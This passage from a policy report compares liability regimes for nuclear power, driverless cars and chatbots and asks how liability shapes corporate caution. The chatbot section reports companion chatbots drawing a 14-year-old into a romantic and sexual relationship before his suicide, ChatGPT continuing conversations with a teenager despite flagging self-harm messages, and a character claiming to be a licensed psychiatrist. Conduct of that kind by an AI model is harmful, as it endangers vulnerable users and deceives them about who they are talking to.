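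| Shared charge | The owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme, up to about $158m for each reactor | $15.0bn |
| 5% surcharge | The same owners, up to about $7.9m for each reactor | $0.75bn |
| **Total** | | **About $16.3bn** |

If the harm is greater still, Congress has to decide whether to provide more, and the Act doesn't specify where that money would come from. One of the 95 reactors has closed but still takes part. The other 94 are at 54 sites, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy* (2026).

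Suppose an accident does $10 billion of harm to the public. The site's insurers pay the first $500 million. The owners of the 95 reactors split the remaining $9.5 billion, paying $100 million per reactor. A company that owns only the reactor that failed therefore pays $100 million, or 1% of the harm. It can spread this over more than four years, because the Act limits the charge to $24.7 million per reactor a year. In a worse accident, the company would pay at most $165.9 million, whether the harm was $17 billion or $170 billion.

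Victims can claim against the operator even if another company caused the accident. The American Nuclear Society, a professional body that supports the Act, explains in *Position Statement #54* that the insurance protects everyone who might be legally responsible. If a faulty valve starts a meltdown, people living nearby don't have to find out who made it, because the same money pays them either way, and one federal court hears all their cases. The valve maker has less to fear from lawsuits, so liability gives it less reason to make good valves. But it also has less reason to leave the industry, as the suppliers of implant makers did. The Society thinks many suppliers would have stayed out of nuclear power without this protection.

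After a severe release of radiation, which the law calls an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", the operator must also give up most of its legal defences. It can't avoid paying damages by showing that it took reasonable care or that the victim was careless, so its liability is in effect strict. After a lesser accident, it keeps its usual defences.

### Three Mile Island

The largest set of claims followed the partial meltdown of a reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in 1979. The insurers opened a local office within three days and began advancing money to families who had left their homes. They paid about $1.2 million to 3,170 people for evacuation costs, and more than $92,000 to 636 people for lost wages. In 1981 they agreed to pay another $20 million for economic losses within 25 miles of the plant and $5 million for a public health fund. By the time the last lawsuit ended in 2003,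 they had paid about $71 million.

Much of that money went to expenses rather than victims. Of the roughly $70 million paid by 1997, settlements took $42 million and expenses $28 million, or 67 cents in expenses for every dollar of compensation. That rate is much lower than in the vaccine lawsuits, but far higher than the 13 cents per dollar that the vaccine fund has paid lawyers.

Three Mile Island's $140 million of insurance covered the claims from its 1979 accident, so the other operators paid nothing. No American accident has been costly enough to reach the layer of coverage that operators share. Insurers paid about $522 million on all nuclear liability policies between 1957 and 2018, roughly the amount of insurance one site must now carry. The record suggests the scheme can pay modest claims quickly, but nobody knows how well it would handle a disaster. The 2011 Fukushima accident in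 Japan did more than $90 billion of harm to the public.

### Why operators watch one another

Suppose a company with one reactor could install equipment that cuts the yearly chance of a $10 billion accident from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000. The equipment would prevent an average of $900,000 of harm a year, and the savings would go to several parties:

| Who saves | Average saving per year |
|---|---|
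| The company itself | $9,000 |
| Its liability insurer | $45,000 |
| The owners of the other 94 reactors | $846,000 |

The company has other reasons to buy the equipment, above all that an accident could destroy its reactor. But nearly all the savings on compensation for harm to the public go to other operators. They would gain by making the company install the equipment, but each saves only $9,000 per reactor, so no single operator would do much about it. They need an organisation that acts for them all.

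The nuclear industry has three such organisations, which Trout (2024) describes in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*. American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies, sells all the liability insurance in the first layer. It sends specialised engineers to inspect plants and gives operators its reports and recommendations. Because serious accidents are rare, it works out how one might unfold instead of relying on past claims. It has no competitor that could win customers by inspecting less, a problem that was common in cyber insurance.

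The second organisation is Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer owned by the utilities. Since Three Mile Island, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has required operators to insure the cost of making a damaged reactor safe and decontaminating the site, currently for at least $1.06 billion. Only NEIL sells this insurance. NEIL requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the industry founded after Three Mile Island to inspect plants and spread good practice. A company that left INPO could therefore lose the insurance it needs to run a reactor.

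The clearest evidence that INPO changed anyone's conduct is a case from Joseph Rees's 1996 book *Hostages of Each Other*, which Trout cites. When a utility's managers ignored INPO's warnings, INPO took the unusual step of showing the warnings to the company's board and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs, which other managers presumably noticed. Trout reports that commentators have found INPO very effective, but their judgment rests on case studies, and there is no group of similar plants outside INPO to compare its members with.

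It is also unclear how much the shared charge contributed to INPO's success. The shared layer already existed in 1979, yet the utilities founded INPO only after an accident that cost most of them nothing under the scheme. In a later article, Rees and Neil Gunningham attribute cooperation mainly to peer pressure, fragile public trust and the constant threat of tougher regulation. Any of these could matter more to a utility than a small chance of paying $158 million.

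### What the cap is worth to operators

Critics call the cap a subsidy, because operators don't have to insure against the harm above it. Economists measure the subsidy as the difference between the premium for full insurance and the premium for insurance up to the cap. Their estimates are far apart:

| Estimate | Subsidy per reactor per year |
|---|---|
| Dubin and Rothwell, 1990 | Up to $33m |
| The same, after Heyes and Liston-Heyes's correction in 1998 | About $3m to $8m |
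| Congressional Budget Office, 2008 | About $0.6m |

Dubin and Rothwell estimated the subsidy by extrapolating from the premiums operators paid for their existing insurance to larger accidents. Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, found that Dubin and Rothwell had misread the insurance contracts and overstated the subsidy by a factor of four to ten. But in a 2002 article for the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, Heyes warned readers not to trust either estimate. The method assumes that insurers know the true chance of a disaster and set premiums to match, and Heyes doubts that they do. The top of Heyes's own range for the subsidy was 60 times the bottom.

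The Congressional Budget Office's *Results and Implications of the Analysis* estimated the subsidy from two government studies, one of how often fatal accidents might happen and one of how much damage they would do, rather than from premiums. It concluded that the subsidy was worth less than 1% of the cost of electricity from a new plant. However, its published figures are inconsistent. It puts the frequency of an accident costing about $500 billion at three in 100 million years, which works out to an average of $15,000 a year, not the published $600,000. Smaller accidents may account for part of the gap, but the analysis doesn't say so. It warns that the estimate is imprecise, but adds that even a subsidy ten times as large would be worth only about 1% of a new plant's costs.

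The industry regards the cap as essential, which is odd if the subsidy is that small. As vice president, Dick Cheney said nobody would invest in nuclear plants unless Congress renewed the Act. One explanation is that investors care about the worst case as well as the average. A utility could afford a premium of $600,000, but no insurer would sell it $500 billion of cover at any price, so without a cap its owners would risk losing everything.

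This suggests that the cap mainly affects the activity level, by allowing companies to build reactors at all. Even with the cap, the number of American reactors has been largely stagnant for two decades, mostly because gas and renewable energy were cheaper, and 13 reactors closed between 2013 and 2022.

### Whether the cap makes operators less careful

In theory, a cap can also lead operators to take less care. Heyes accepts this but found little or no hard evidence for it. Even with the cap, an operator would lose its reactor and its reputation in a serious accident. Those losses would be enormous, though still well below the $100 billion of harm that Heyes thought the worst accident could cause.

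Regulators may prevent operators from cutting corners, but probably not completely. In a Canadian court case about a similar cap, the economist Ralph Winter discussed an internal memo from the utility Ontario Hydro. He testified that the company had some choice over safety even under regulation, and that it looked for cheaper alternatives to spending more on safety. This shows that a regulated operator weighs costs, but not that the company would have spent more if its liability had been unlimited.

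The cap may also be lower than it needs to be. Operators must buy as much liability insurance as the market will sell, currently $500 million per site. But Koplow points out in *Nuclear Power*, a report for the advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists, that operators can insure their own losses for far more. Even the minimum insurance the law requires for cleaning up a site, $1.06 billion, is more than twice the private insurance that covers everyone outside it.

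Researchers would need a natural experiment like those in Texas and Michigan to measure how the cap affects safety, but nuclear power offers none. The United States has never had a commercial nuclear industry without a cap, and a licensing agency has overseen it from the start. The limits rose from about $9.5 billion in 2002 to $16.3 billion now, but they rose for the whole industry. INPO and the rule on clean-up insurance both followed the same accident, so their effects are also hard to separate.

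A partial test might compare companies that own one reactor, which would pay 1% of the harm from a $10 billion accident, with companies that own twenty, which would pay about a fifth. But large owners also have more experience and money. Serious accidents are so rare that researchers would have to study minor faults instead, and a company that is good at preventing those may not be as good at preventing disasters.

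### Proposals to copy the scheme for AI

Several writers want a version of Price-Anderson for AI. Trout's 2024 proposal would make developers of the most advanced models strictly liable, up to a cap, for "Critical AI Occurrences", which are events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have. Only the developer would be liable, and it would have to carry insurance. Besides the problem of judgment-proof firms, Trout is concerned that whichever developer most underestimates the danger of its model is likely to move fastest and so end up leading the industry. With compulsory insurance, that developer would have to pay a premium based on someone else's estimate of the danger before anything went wrong.

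*Reinsuring AI* (2025) proposes three layers: compulsory private insurance, an industry pool for recurring losses short of catastrophe, and federal reinsurance for rare disasters. In the nuclear scheme, by contrast, the pool pays only after a very large accident. If a pool paid for routine accidents, careful developers would subsidise careless ones unless the pool charged the careless ones more.

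*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a third version. It cites a sketch by Trout and colleagues in which private insurance would cover about $500 million and an industry pool would add tens of billions, with the government backing both. CSIS wants Congress to prepare such a scheme but not authorise it until there are better data on losses.

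The small number of leading AI developers is a problem for all three. Suppose five developers share a $20 billion pool equally, so that each would pay at most $4 billion after an accident at any of them. With so few members, each would have a much larger stake in the others' safety than a nuclear operator has. But Trout estimates that companies such as Alphabet and Microsoft could each pay $20 billion themselves. For them, the scheme would cut the cost of causing a $20 billion accident by about 80%, which would weaken their own reason to be careful. A smaller developer might not have $4 billion, especially if the accident had scared investors away from the industry.

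An equal split among AI developers would also seem unfair, because one may have a hundred times the revenue of another, whereas reactors are similar enough for each to owe the same amount. Charging by revenue would put most of the cost on the largest company, even if it was the safest.

Trout's cap would be much higher than $20 billion. Trout suggests that a cap far above $200 billion would make developers release less without making them more careful, which implies that a cap near $200 billion could be useful. But Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer almost no cover for AI catastrophes above about $50 billion, so developers or the government would have to provide the rest. Tran doubts that public money should be used for this, since AI companies work mainly for profit and a government guarantee could leave the public with the losses.

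The limits of the harm are also harder to define for AI than for a nuclear accident. A radiation leak has a place and a time, and instruments can measure it, so ordinary American insurance policies can exclude nuclear accidents without much confusion about who covers what. If a criminal used an AI model to find a flaw in a hospital's computers, and patients died when the systems failed, lawyers could argue for years about whether the model, the criminal or the hospital's poor security caused the deaths, and whether this was a critical occurrence. As an example of how expensive such disputes can be, CSIS cites the one between the drug company Merck and its insurers over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to a claim of about $1.4 billion after a 2017 cyberattack. They settled in 2024.

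It is also less obvious who should bear the liability for AI. Price-Anderson puts it on the company that runs the reactor, not the one that designed it, and the AI equivalent of that company is the deployer. Trout would put it on the developer, because developers know more about their models and deployers can do less to prevent harm as models become more autonomous. This makes sense for an agent that runs on the developer's own servers. But making only the developer liable would give a power company that downloads a model less reason to be careful when connecting it to its control room.

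Trout expects a pooled insurer to inspect AI developers and spread good practice, as American Nuclear Insurers and INPO do. But an AI developer that shares its test results may reveal to competitors what its next model can do, whereas a utility loses no customers by teaching another how to maintain a pump. CSIS suggests an anonymous database of AI incidents, modelled on one for aviation. Pilots and air traffic controllers submit tens of thousands of reports a year to the aviation database because it removes their names and gives them some protection from punishment. Anonymity would be harder to preserve in AI, where three developers supply most of the models that businesses use.

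INPO could also report an uncooperative utility to an agency with the power to shut its plant. In the United States, an AI insurer that found a dangerous model would have no such agency to report it to. The insurer could still refuse to insure the developer, which would stop a release if insurance were compulsory.

A liability cap can last much longer than its original justification. Congress passed Price-Anderson in 1957, intending to protect a young industry for ten years. It has since extended the law five times, most recently in 2024, when it continued the scheme for new reactors until the end of 2065.

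## Driverless cars: who pays for a crash and how cautiously the car is deployed

Self-driving cars are a closer comparison for AI agents than nuclear reactors are. Their makers can change the software overnight, the cars endanger strangers as well as customers, and they have driven enough miles to have a track record. The companies also differ in who they expect to pay for a crash.

Engineers grade driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while a human watches the road. At Level 3, the human may look away in certain conditions but must take over when the car signals. A Level 4 car needs no driver within a defined area.

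| | Tesla Full Self-Driving | Mercedes Drive Pilot | Waymo robotaxis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Who answers for the driving | The driver | Mercedes, within narrow conditions | Waymo, which has no driver to blame |
| Roads | Almost any | Some freeways in California and Nevada; all German motorways | Streets in 15 American metro areas; freeways in five, until November 2026 |
| Top speed | Freeway speed | 40 mph in the US; 59 mph in Germany | Freeway speed, until November 2026 |
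| Time and weather | Left to the driver | In California, daylight without heavy rain or fog | Day and night, with limits when roads may flood |

### Tesla and the Benavides verdict

Tesla says a driver must constantly supervise Full Self-Driving, according to The Star's *Mercedes-Benz beats Tesla for California's approval of automated driving tech* (2023). Carmakers assign their own systems an automation level. InsideHook's *One Automaker Is Finally Accepting Responsibility for Its Semi-Autonomous Cars* quotes the *New York Times* calling this a loophole, because a company can advertise self-driving while leaving liability with the driver. Tesla also needs no California permit for a Level 2 system, because the state requires one only from Level 3 upwards.

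The best-known test of this arrangement began with a crash in Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019. George McGee was using Autopilot, an older Level 2 system, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. His Tesla went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33% (Marquette University Law School, *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla*, 2025). The jury decided that Autopilot's design and rollout had helped make drivers inattentive (Autoblog, *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*). Tesla's share of the compensation was $42.6 million, which implies a total loss of about $129 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages.

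Without punitive damages, Tesla would have paid for only a third of the loss. A developer in the worked example that expected to pay so little would do no extra testing. Punitive damages raised the amount Tesla owed to nearly twice the whole loss. But Fortune (2025) reports that many similar cases had been dismissed or settled before trial, so Tesla's average cost per crash is probably much lower.

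Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million. Leaving aside legal costs, it could expect to save money by refusing only if it thought the chance of a verdict this large was below 25%. It may also have refused because a large settlement would encourage other victims to sue.

The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it, Insurance Journal (2026) reported. By July the case was before an appeals court. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked it to overturn the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026). That limit would cut the total award from $243 million to about $170 million. The attorneys general argue that excessive punitive damages discourage useful innovation. A Florida bill to limit the liability of companies that make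 driver-assistance systems had stalled in committee in March.

It is hard to find any change to Tesla's cars that the verdict caused. Tesla had already added warnings to about two million American cars in December 2023, after a federal safety investigation, and had put the word "Supervised" after Full Self-Driving in 2024. The clearest change after the verdict came in early 2026, when Tesla dropped the name Autopilot from its California marketing, but California had threatened to suspend Tesla's sales for misleading buyers. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) links to news that Tesla had avoided the suspension, so the state's threat is a better explanation for the change than the verdict.

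Tesla became less cautious in one respect. In December 2025 its chief executive, Elon Musk, said the newest version of Full Self-Driving would let drivers text in some traffic conditions. Tesla may still be waiting for the appeal. It may also fear that a redesign would look like an admission, as medical device makers did when they held back new products during litigation.

### Mercedes and the narrow promise

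In March 2022, Mercedes said it would accept liability for crashes caused by malfunctions in its Level 3 technology, according to WardsAuto's *Mercedes-Benz Takes Legal Responsibility for Its Level 3 Technology*. Hope (2022), in *Mercedes to be Responsible for Crashes Involving Drive Pilot System*, notes that no carmaker had done this before and that Mercedes excluded drivers who fail in their duty of care. The system, Drive Pilot, gives the driver ten seconds' warning when it meets roadworks, a tunnel or bad weather. Mercedes' responsibility ends when the driver takes over, according to the British article *Mercedes to accept legal responsibility for accidents involving self-driving cars*.

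The promise may add little to existing law. In a May 2024 explanation of German law, Mercedes-Benz wrote that, as with conventional cars, a careless driver and the car's keeper are liable for an accident, and the manufacturer may also be liable if a defect caused the damage. A public promise could still affect a trial, because a company that has told drivers they may watch a film can't easily blame them for being inattentive.

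A company also cannot promise that its customers will avoid prosecution. JURIST's *Level 3 Automated Vehicles and Criminal Law* (2023) points out that an American court could hold a driver criminally responsible for a crash whatever the owner's manual said. A Drive Pilot owner might therefore keep watching the road, which would defeat the purpose of buying the system.

Mercedes released Drive Pilot under tight limits. Its 2023 California permit allowed the system only on certain highways, in daylight and at up to 40 mph, and excluded construction zones, according to the California Department of Motor Vehicles (2023). Owners had to watch a training video before Mercedes would switch the system on. Mercedes also had to show that it had insurance or a bond worth $5 million, which would cover only about 2% of what the Miami jury ordered Tesla to pay.

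Mercedes attributed the 40 mph limit mostly to government regulation, according to InsideEVs. Regulation explains less in Germany, where the law allows Level 3 cars to travel at 130 km/h (81 mph). Mercedes-Benz's *Approved* (2024) announced a top speed of 95 km/h (59 mph) and a goal of reaching 130 km/h by the end of the decade. Engineering probably explains much of the gap, since a faster car has to see further ahead. Liability may matter too, because Mercedes can't count on an attentive driver to correct a mistake.

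In 2026 Mercedes left Drive Pilot out of the updated S-Class, its most expensive saloon. It instead offered MB.Drive Assist Pro, a Level 2 system that handles city traffic and will be available across the United States. WardsAuto reports that this system lacks all the backups a Level 3 car needs in case its steering, brakes or power fail. Mercedes said it left out Drive Pilot because of American regulation and the system's limited value to customers, and that it was still working on a Level 3 system for speeds of up to 81 mph.

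S&P Global (2026) names liability, along with development costs and regulation, as a main reason carmakers are moving from Level 3 to advanced Level 2 systems. Stellantis, which owns Jeep and Peugeot, shelved its own automated-driving programme in 2025. It cited cost, the difficulty of validating the system and limited customer interest, but not liability.

The two Mercedes systems are the best comparison because they come from the same company. Mercedes limited the system it accepted responsibility for to slow traffic on a few freeways and built in backups, while the system that left the driver responsible had fewer backups and was offered for city streets nationwide. But a Level 3 system like the first also needs state approval in the United States, so the comparison can't separate the effect of liability from that of permits.

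If liability did contribute to the change, Mercedes responded partly by selling a product whose crashes someone else would pay for. An AI developer could do the same by labelling its agent "supervised" and asking the user to approve every step. If the user soon approved everything without reading it, the agent would be no safer.

### Waymo's crash record and its freeway problems

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, develops its driving system and owns its cars, so after a crash it can't blame a driver or a careless owner. But it doesn't have to pay for every crash, because American victims generally still have to prove negligence or a defect.

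By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven about 271 million miles without a human at the wheel. Waymo calculates that they had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, or about 3 crashes instead of 58. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the company puts the reduction in all injury crashes at 82%.

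These figures include crashes regardless of who was at fault. Understanding AI reviewed 45 of Waymo's most serious crashes, and the one most clearly Waymo's fault was a mechanical failure in which a wheel came off.

Independent researchers also found fewer crashes, though by a smaller margin. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American car insurers fund, studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It found that the cars had 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police than human drivers did, but a higher rate than human drivers in Austin, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). The two studies cover different years and kinds of crash, so they don't contradict each other.

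Waymo's record is strong evidence that its cars are safer than human drivers on the streets where they operate. It provides little evidence about the effect of liability rules, because it doesn't compare Waymo's cars with robotaxis whose operators faced a different rule.

Waymo's trouble with freeway construction zones in 2026 is more useful for that purpose:

| When | What its cars did | What followed |
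|---|---|---|
| April | Drove past closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix six times | Waymo's own safety committee restricted freeway driving |
| 18 May | Seven cars entered closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area | The committee restricted freeway driving again the next day; Waymo updated the software and began to return to freeways on 25 June |
| 1 October to 9 November | Eleven more incidents in closed lanes | California banned its driverless cars from freeways on 11 November; Waymo stopped freeway rides in every state |

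The first two rows come from Waymo's account in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (NHTSA, 2026), a filing with the federal road safety agency. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports from later filings that the October and November incidents caused no collisions or injuries. There was no injury to sue over, so liability could influence Waymo only through fear of a future crash.

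That fear may help explain the quick restrictions in April and May, although Waymo also had its reputation and permits to protect. The fear did not prevent the autumn incidents, eight of which happened between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo ended its freeway service only after the state intervened. The company may have judged that the expected cost of a crash was still low. The California DMV judged the same driving "an imminent hazard to public safety" because construction workers were present. The DMV will lift the ban when Waymo shows that its fix works, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*.

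Waymo also stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the California order had no force. Liability may have been one reason. If a Waymo had killed a worker in Phoenix the following week, the family's lawyer could have told the jury that a regulator had just warned the company about that danger. A regulator's finding in one state can therefore strengthen negligence claims in other states.

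Later in November, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its cars twice. One recall was for the closed lanes, and for now the only remedy is to keep the cars off freeways. The other was for cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand, a problem Waymo had already fixed with new software. Waymo had responded similarly in the spring, when its cars drove into floodwater. According to NHTSA, it had tightened its limits on driving in bad weather by 20 April, while it worked on a fix, and it filed a recall about two weeks later.

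### Permits, and the limits of comparing three companies

Permits explain much of the pace of Waymo's expansion. In California, a company needs the DMV's approval before it drives in a new area, and the DMV must be satisfied that the cars pose no "unreasonable risk", according to the state's utilities commission (CPUC, 2026). The commission must then approve the passenger service. The DMV approved the rest of the Bay Area and much of Southern California in 2025, but the commission did so only in August 2026, according to *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area* (Maxwell, 2026). An outsider who saw Waymo staying out of these areas in early 2026 might have mistaken this delay for the company's own caution. Even with both approvals, though, Waymo said it would expand gradually.

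Liability explains only part of how cautiously companies deploy driverless cars. Like Waymo, Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, had no driver to blame for a crash. Yet in August 2023, just after the commission let it operate commercially around the clock, its cars blocked emergency workers, froze at intersections and collided with a fire engine, according to a paper for the California State Assembly. That October, one of its cars dragged a pedestrian who had been thrown into its path, and the DMV suspended its permits. Waymo and Cruise operated under the same liability rules in the same city, so other differences between them must explain much of the difference in their records.

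Tesla, Mercedes and Waymo also differ in many other ways. They use different sensors, and Tesla sells cars that people drive wherever they like, while Waymo runs a fleet in areas it has mapped. A robotaxi company has no human in the car to correct its mistakes, so it would need to be more careful even if nobody could sue.

The companies also chose their own liability arrangements. Mercedes may have accepted responsibility because it had already built a cautious system, in which case caution led to liability rather than the reverse. Researchers could use a natural experiment, following one company's cars as some states moved liability from drivers to manufacturers, but this wouldn't work if the company used the same software in every state.

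### Liability and the launch date

A driverless car can prevent crashes as well as cause them, so launching it too late also leads to deaths. In *Smart products* (2022), Herbert Dawid and Gerd Muehlheusser model a company that decides when to launch a product such as a driverless car and how much to invest in its safety before and after launch. Heavier liability gives the company a reason to invest more in safety, because each crash costs it more, but also a reason to delay the launch, because early sales are less profitable.

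An example shows why the delay can matter. Suppose a robotaxi company could replace trips on which human drivers now cause $50 million of harm a year. It would earn $20 million a year before paying for any crashes. Its cars would cause $60 million of harm a year with today's software, $30 million with next year's and $10 million from the third year on.

A strictly liable company would lose money by operating in the first two years, so it would launch in the third. Without liability, it would launch immediately. Society's gain each year is the company's $20 million plus the $50 million of harm that human drivers no longer cause, minus the harm the robotaxis cause.

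| | Gain in year 1 | Gain in year 2 | Gain in each later year | Total over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $0 | $0 | $60m | $480m |
| No liability, and the company keeps improving its cars | $10m | $40m | $60m | **$530m** |
| No liability, and the company stops improving its cars | $10m | $10m | $10m | $100m |

Strict liability costs society $50 million by delaying the launch. But it is worth $380 million if the company would stop improving its cars without it. The case for a liability shield therefore depends heavily on whether something else, such as customers or a regulator, would keep the company improving its cars. The example assumes that the software improves equally fast before and after launch. If the company learns more from real passengers than from testing, a delay costs more.

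The company delays its launch because it must pay for the crashes it causes but earns nothing for those it prevents. If human drivers had to pay for all $50 million of the harm they cause, they would pay up to $50 million more for robotaxis to avoid that cost, and a strictly liable company could profitably launch in the first year. So part of the problem is that careful drivers don't pay for the harm they cause, and uninsured drivers often can't afford to.

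### Britain's rule: the insurer pays first

Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 separates who compensates the victim from who finally bears the loss. Suppose a car that is driving itself injures a cyclist. The car's insurer must pay, and the cyclist doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless or that the software was defective. The insurer can then try to recover the money from anyone who would have been liable to the cyclist, such as the car's manufacturer.

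The insurer can reduce the payment if the cyclist was partly to blame. A policy can also exclude compensation for an owner who tampered with the software or failed to install an update they should have known was safety-critical. This gives owners a reason to install updates, which matters for any AI system that its developer can't update without the user's help.

How careful the rule makes manufacturers depends on the second step. The Act doesn't make them strictly liable for every crash, so an insurer has to prove a defect or negligence to recover what it paid. If insurers recovered only 60% of what they paid, a manufacturer with the costs in the worked example would do only the standard testing. Insurers can prove a defect more easily than an injured cyclist can, because they can compare many crashes involving the same software.

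Insurance premiums could make up for some of the money that insurers fail to recover. If one model of car crashes more often, insurers can charge its owners more, and buyers will then pay less for it. As with the fuel tanks in Michigan, this works only if premiums reflect the risk of each model. A robotaxi company that owns its cars would pay the higher premium itself.

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds a permit system to these insurance rules. A car needs government authorisation as self-driving, and a named company then answers to the regulator for how it drives. The person in the driver's seat generally can't be prosecuted for how the car drives itself, a protection Mercedes couldn't promise its American customers.

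## Chatbots and AI agents: what companies changed after being sued

Permit requirements partly explain Waymo's caution, but they can't explain that of chatbot companies, which don't need a permit to launch a chatbot in the United States. Several of these companies changed their products soon after being sued. But the lawsuits tended to coincide with newspaper investigations, letters from regulators and new bills, any of which could have prompted the changes.

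### Character.AI and its users under 18

Character.AI's users talk to invented characters, some taken from children's programmes. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after a breakdown closely tied to a romantic and sexual relationship with one of these characters, according to *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Dupré, 2026). His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI and Google that October. Google had recently hired away Character.AI's founders and licensed its technology (McKim, 2026, *What this bankruptcy says about AI startups*).

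| Date | In court | Other pressure | What Character.AI changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Garcia sues | National press coverage | Stricter filters for minors and reminders that the characters aren't real, announced as the suit became public |
| December 2024 | Two Texas families sue | Texas opens an investigation | A separate model for teenagers; reports for parents followed in March 2025 |
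| May 2025 | A judge lets most of Garcia's claims proceed | | No comparable new limit for five months |
| September to October 2025 | More families sue | Federal inquiry, new California law, bill in Congress | Ban on open-ended chat for under-18s, from 25 November |

The company can't have designed the first set of changes in a day. It was probably already working on them, and the lawsuit or reporters' questions may have affected only when it announced them.

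The ruling of May 2025 is more informative. Judge Anne Conway let Garcia argue that the app was a defectively designed product, and declined for now to treat the chatbot's words as protected speech. A free-speech defence could have ended the case, so the ruling must have raised the damages the company expected to pay. If expected damages were the main influence on its caution, the ban should have come soon after.

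Character.AI's ban on minors came in the autumn of 2025, when several pressures had built up. In September the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies to explain how they protected children who use companion chatbots. On 15 September the parents of a 13-year-old girl in Colorado filed *Montoya et al v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al* (Law360, 2025). In October California passed a law on companion chatbots, and two senators introduced a bill to ban them for minors. Character.AI attributed its ban to news reports and questions from regulators. It didn't mention the lawsuits, but a company that is being sued has good reason not to connect the suit with a safety change.

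Character.ai was also trying to sell itself. It had hired an investment bank in August 2025, according to a court declaration described in *Character.ai drew one unusable offer from 28 potential buyers* (Rijo, 2026). The bank approached about 28 parties, who consistently replied that the "litigation and regulatory overhang" was too great. A company in that position would want to drop its riskiest users. If that was part of the reason for the ban, liability affected the company through its potential buyers, before any jury had reached a verdict. But the man who made the declaration was asking a judge to approve a short auction, so he had some reason to stress how hard the company was to sell.

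The filters raised the company's level of care, while the ban lowered its level of activity. In theory, negligence liability does little to reduce activity, but Garcia's case included product liability claims, and the company couldn't know what precautions a jury would consider sufficient. The only sure way to avoid new claims from teenagers was to stop serving them, much as a doctor might avoid risky operations.

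The ban probably reduced harm on Character.AI itself, but nobody has measured how many of the teenagers moved to other chatbots. The ban's effect also depended on identifying which users were teenagers. A year later, state attorneys general said that 2.1 million of the company's American accounts belonged to minors, though some of these may have been inactive.

In January 2026, Character.AI and Google settled with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. The settlements didn't stop states from bringing their own cases. The Kentucky Attorney General alleges that Character.AI designed its characters to entice children and put engagement ahead of their wellbeing. In May, Pennsylvania sued over a character that claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist.

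### OpenAI and parental controls

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI on 26 August. According to their complaint, the company's systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm but had not ended the conversations or alerted anyone.

OpenAI said the same day that it was planning parental controls, and released them on 29 September. Parents can link their account to a teenager's, set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, and receive an alert if the system detects signs of acute distress. In January 2026 OpenAI also began estimating users' ages from their behaviour, so it could apply teenage settings to people who hadn't given their real age.

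OpenAI responded faster than Character.AI had, probably in part because of the lawsuit. But OpenAI also needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware to accept its plan to restructure as a more conventional company. On 5 September, both wrote to OpenAI about the deaths and said its safeguards had not worked. For a few weeks, the attorneys general could do the company more damage than the Raine family could. OpenAI announced its plan to estimate users' ages on 16 September, hours before Raine's father and Garcia testified to the Senate.

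Meta announced a similar change without first facing a lawsuit like Raine. In August 2025 Reuters published internal guidelines that had allowed Meta's chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with children, and a senator opened an investigation. Two weeks later, Meta said it was training the chatbots not to discuss romance, suicide or self-harm with teenagers. Press and political pressure can be enough to produce such a change, so we can't tell from the dates alone whether OpenAI would have done less if nobody had sued. The comparison is rough, however, because Meta could see what was happening to its rivals in court and so also faced the threat of liability.

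Parental controls protect a company in court at least as reliably as they protect teenagers. A *Washington Post* columnist got around OpenAI's controls in about five minutes by logging out and making a new account. If a teenager came to harm, OpenAI could still tell a jury that the parents hadn't used the controls it offered, or that their child had evaded them. The jurors in the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues were quite willing to shift blame to users and victims.

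OpenAI's handling of GPT-4o, the model at the centre of most of these lawsuits, shows how strong commercial pressure can be. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, but brought it back within days for paying customers who missed its warmer manner. The Raine family filed the first of the lawsuits later that month. OpenAI kept offering the model for nearly six more months, until February 2026, when it said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. The lawsuits may have hastened its removal.

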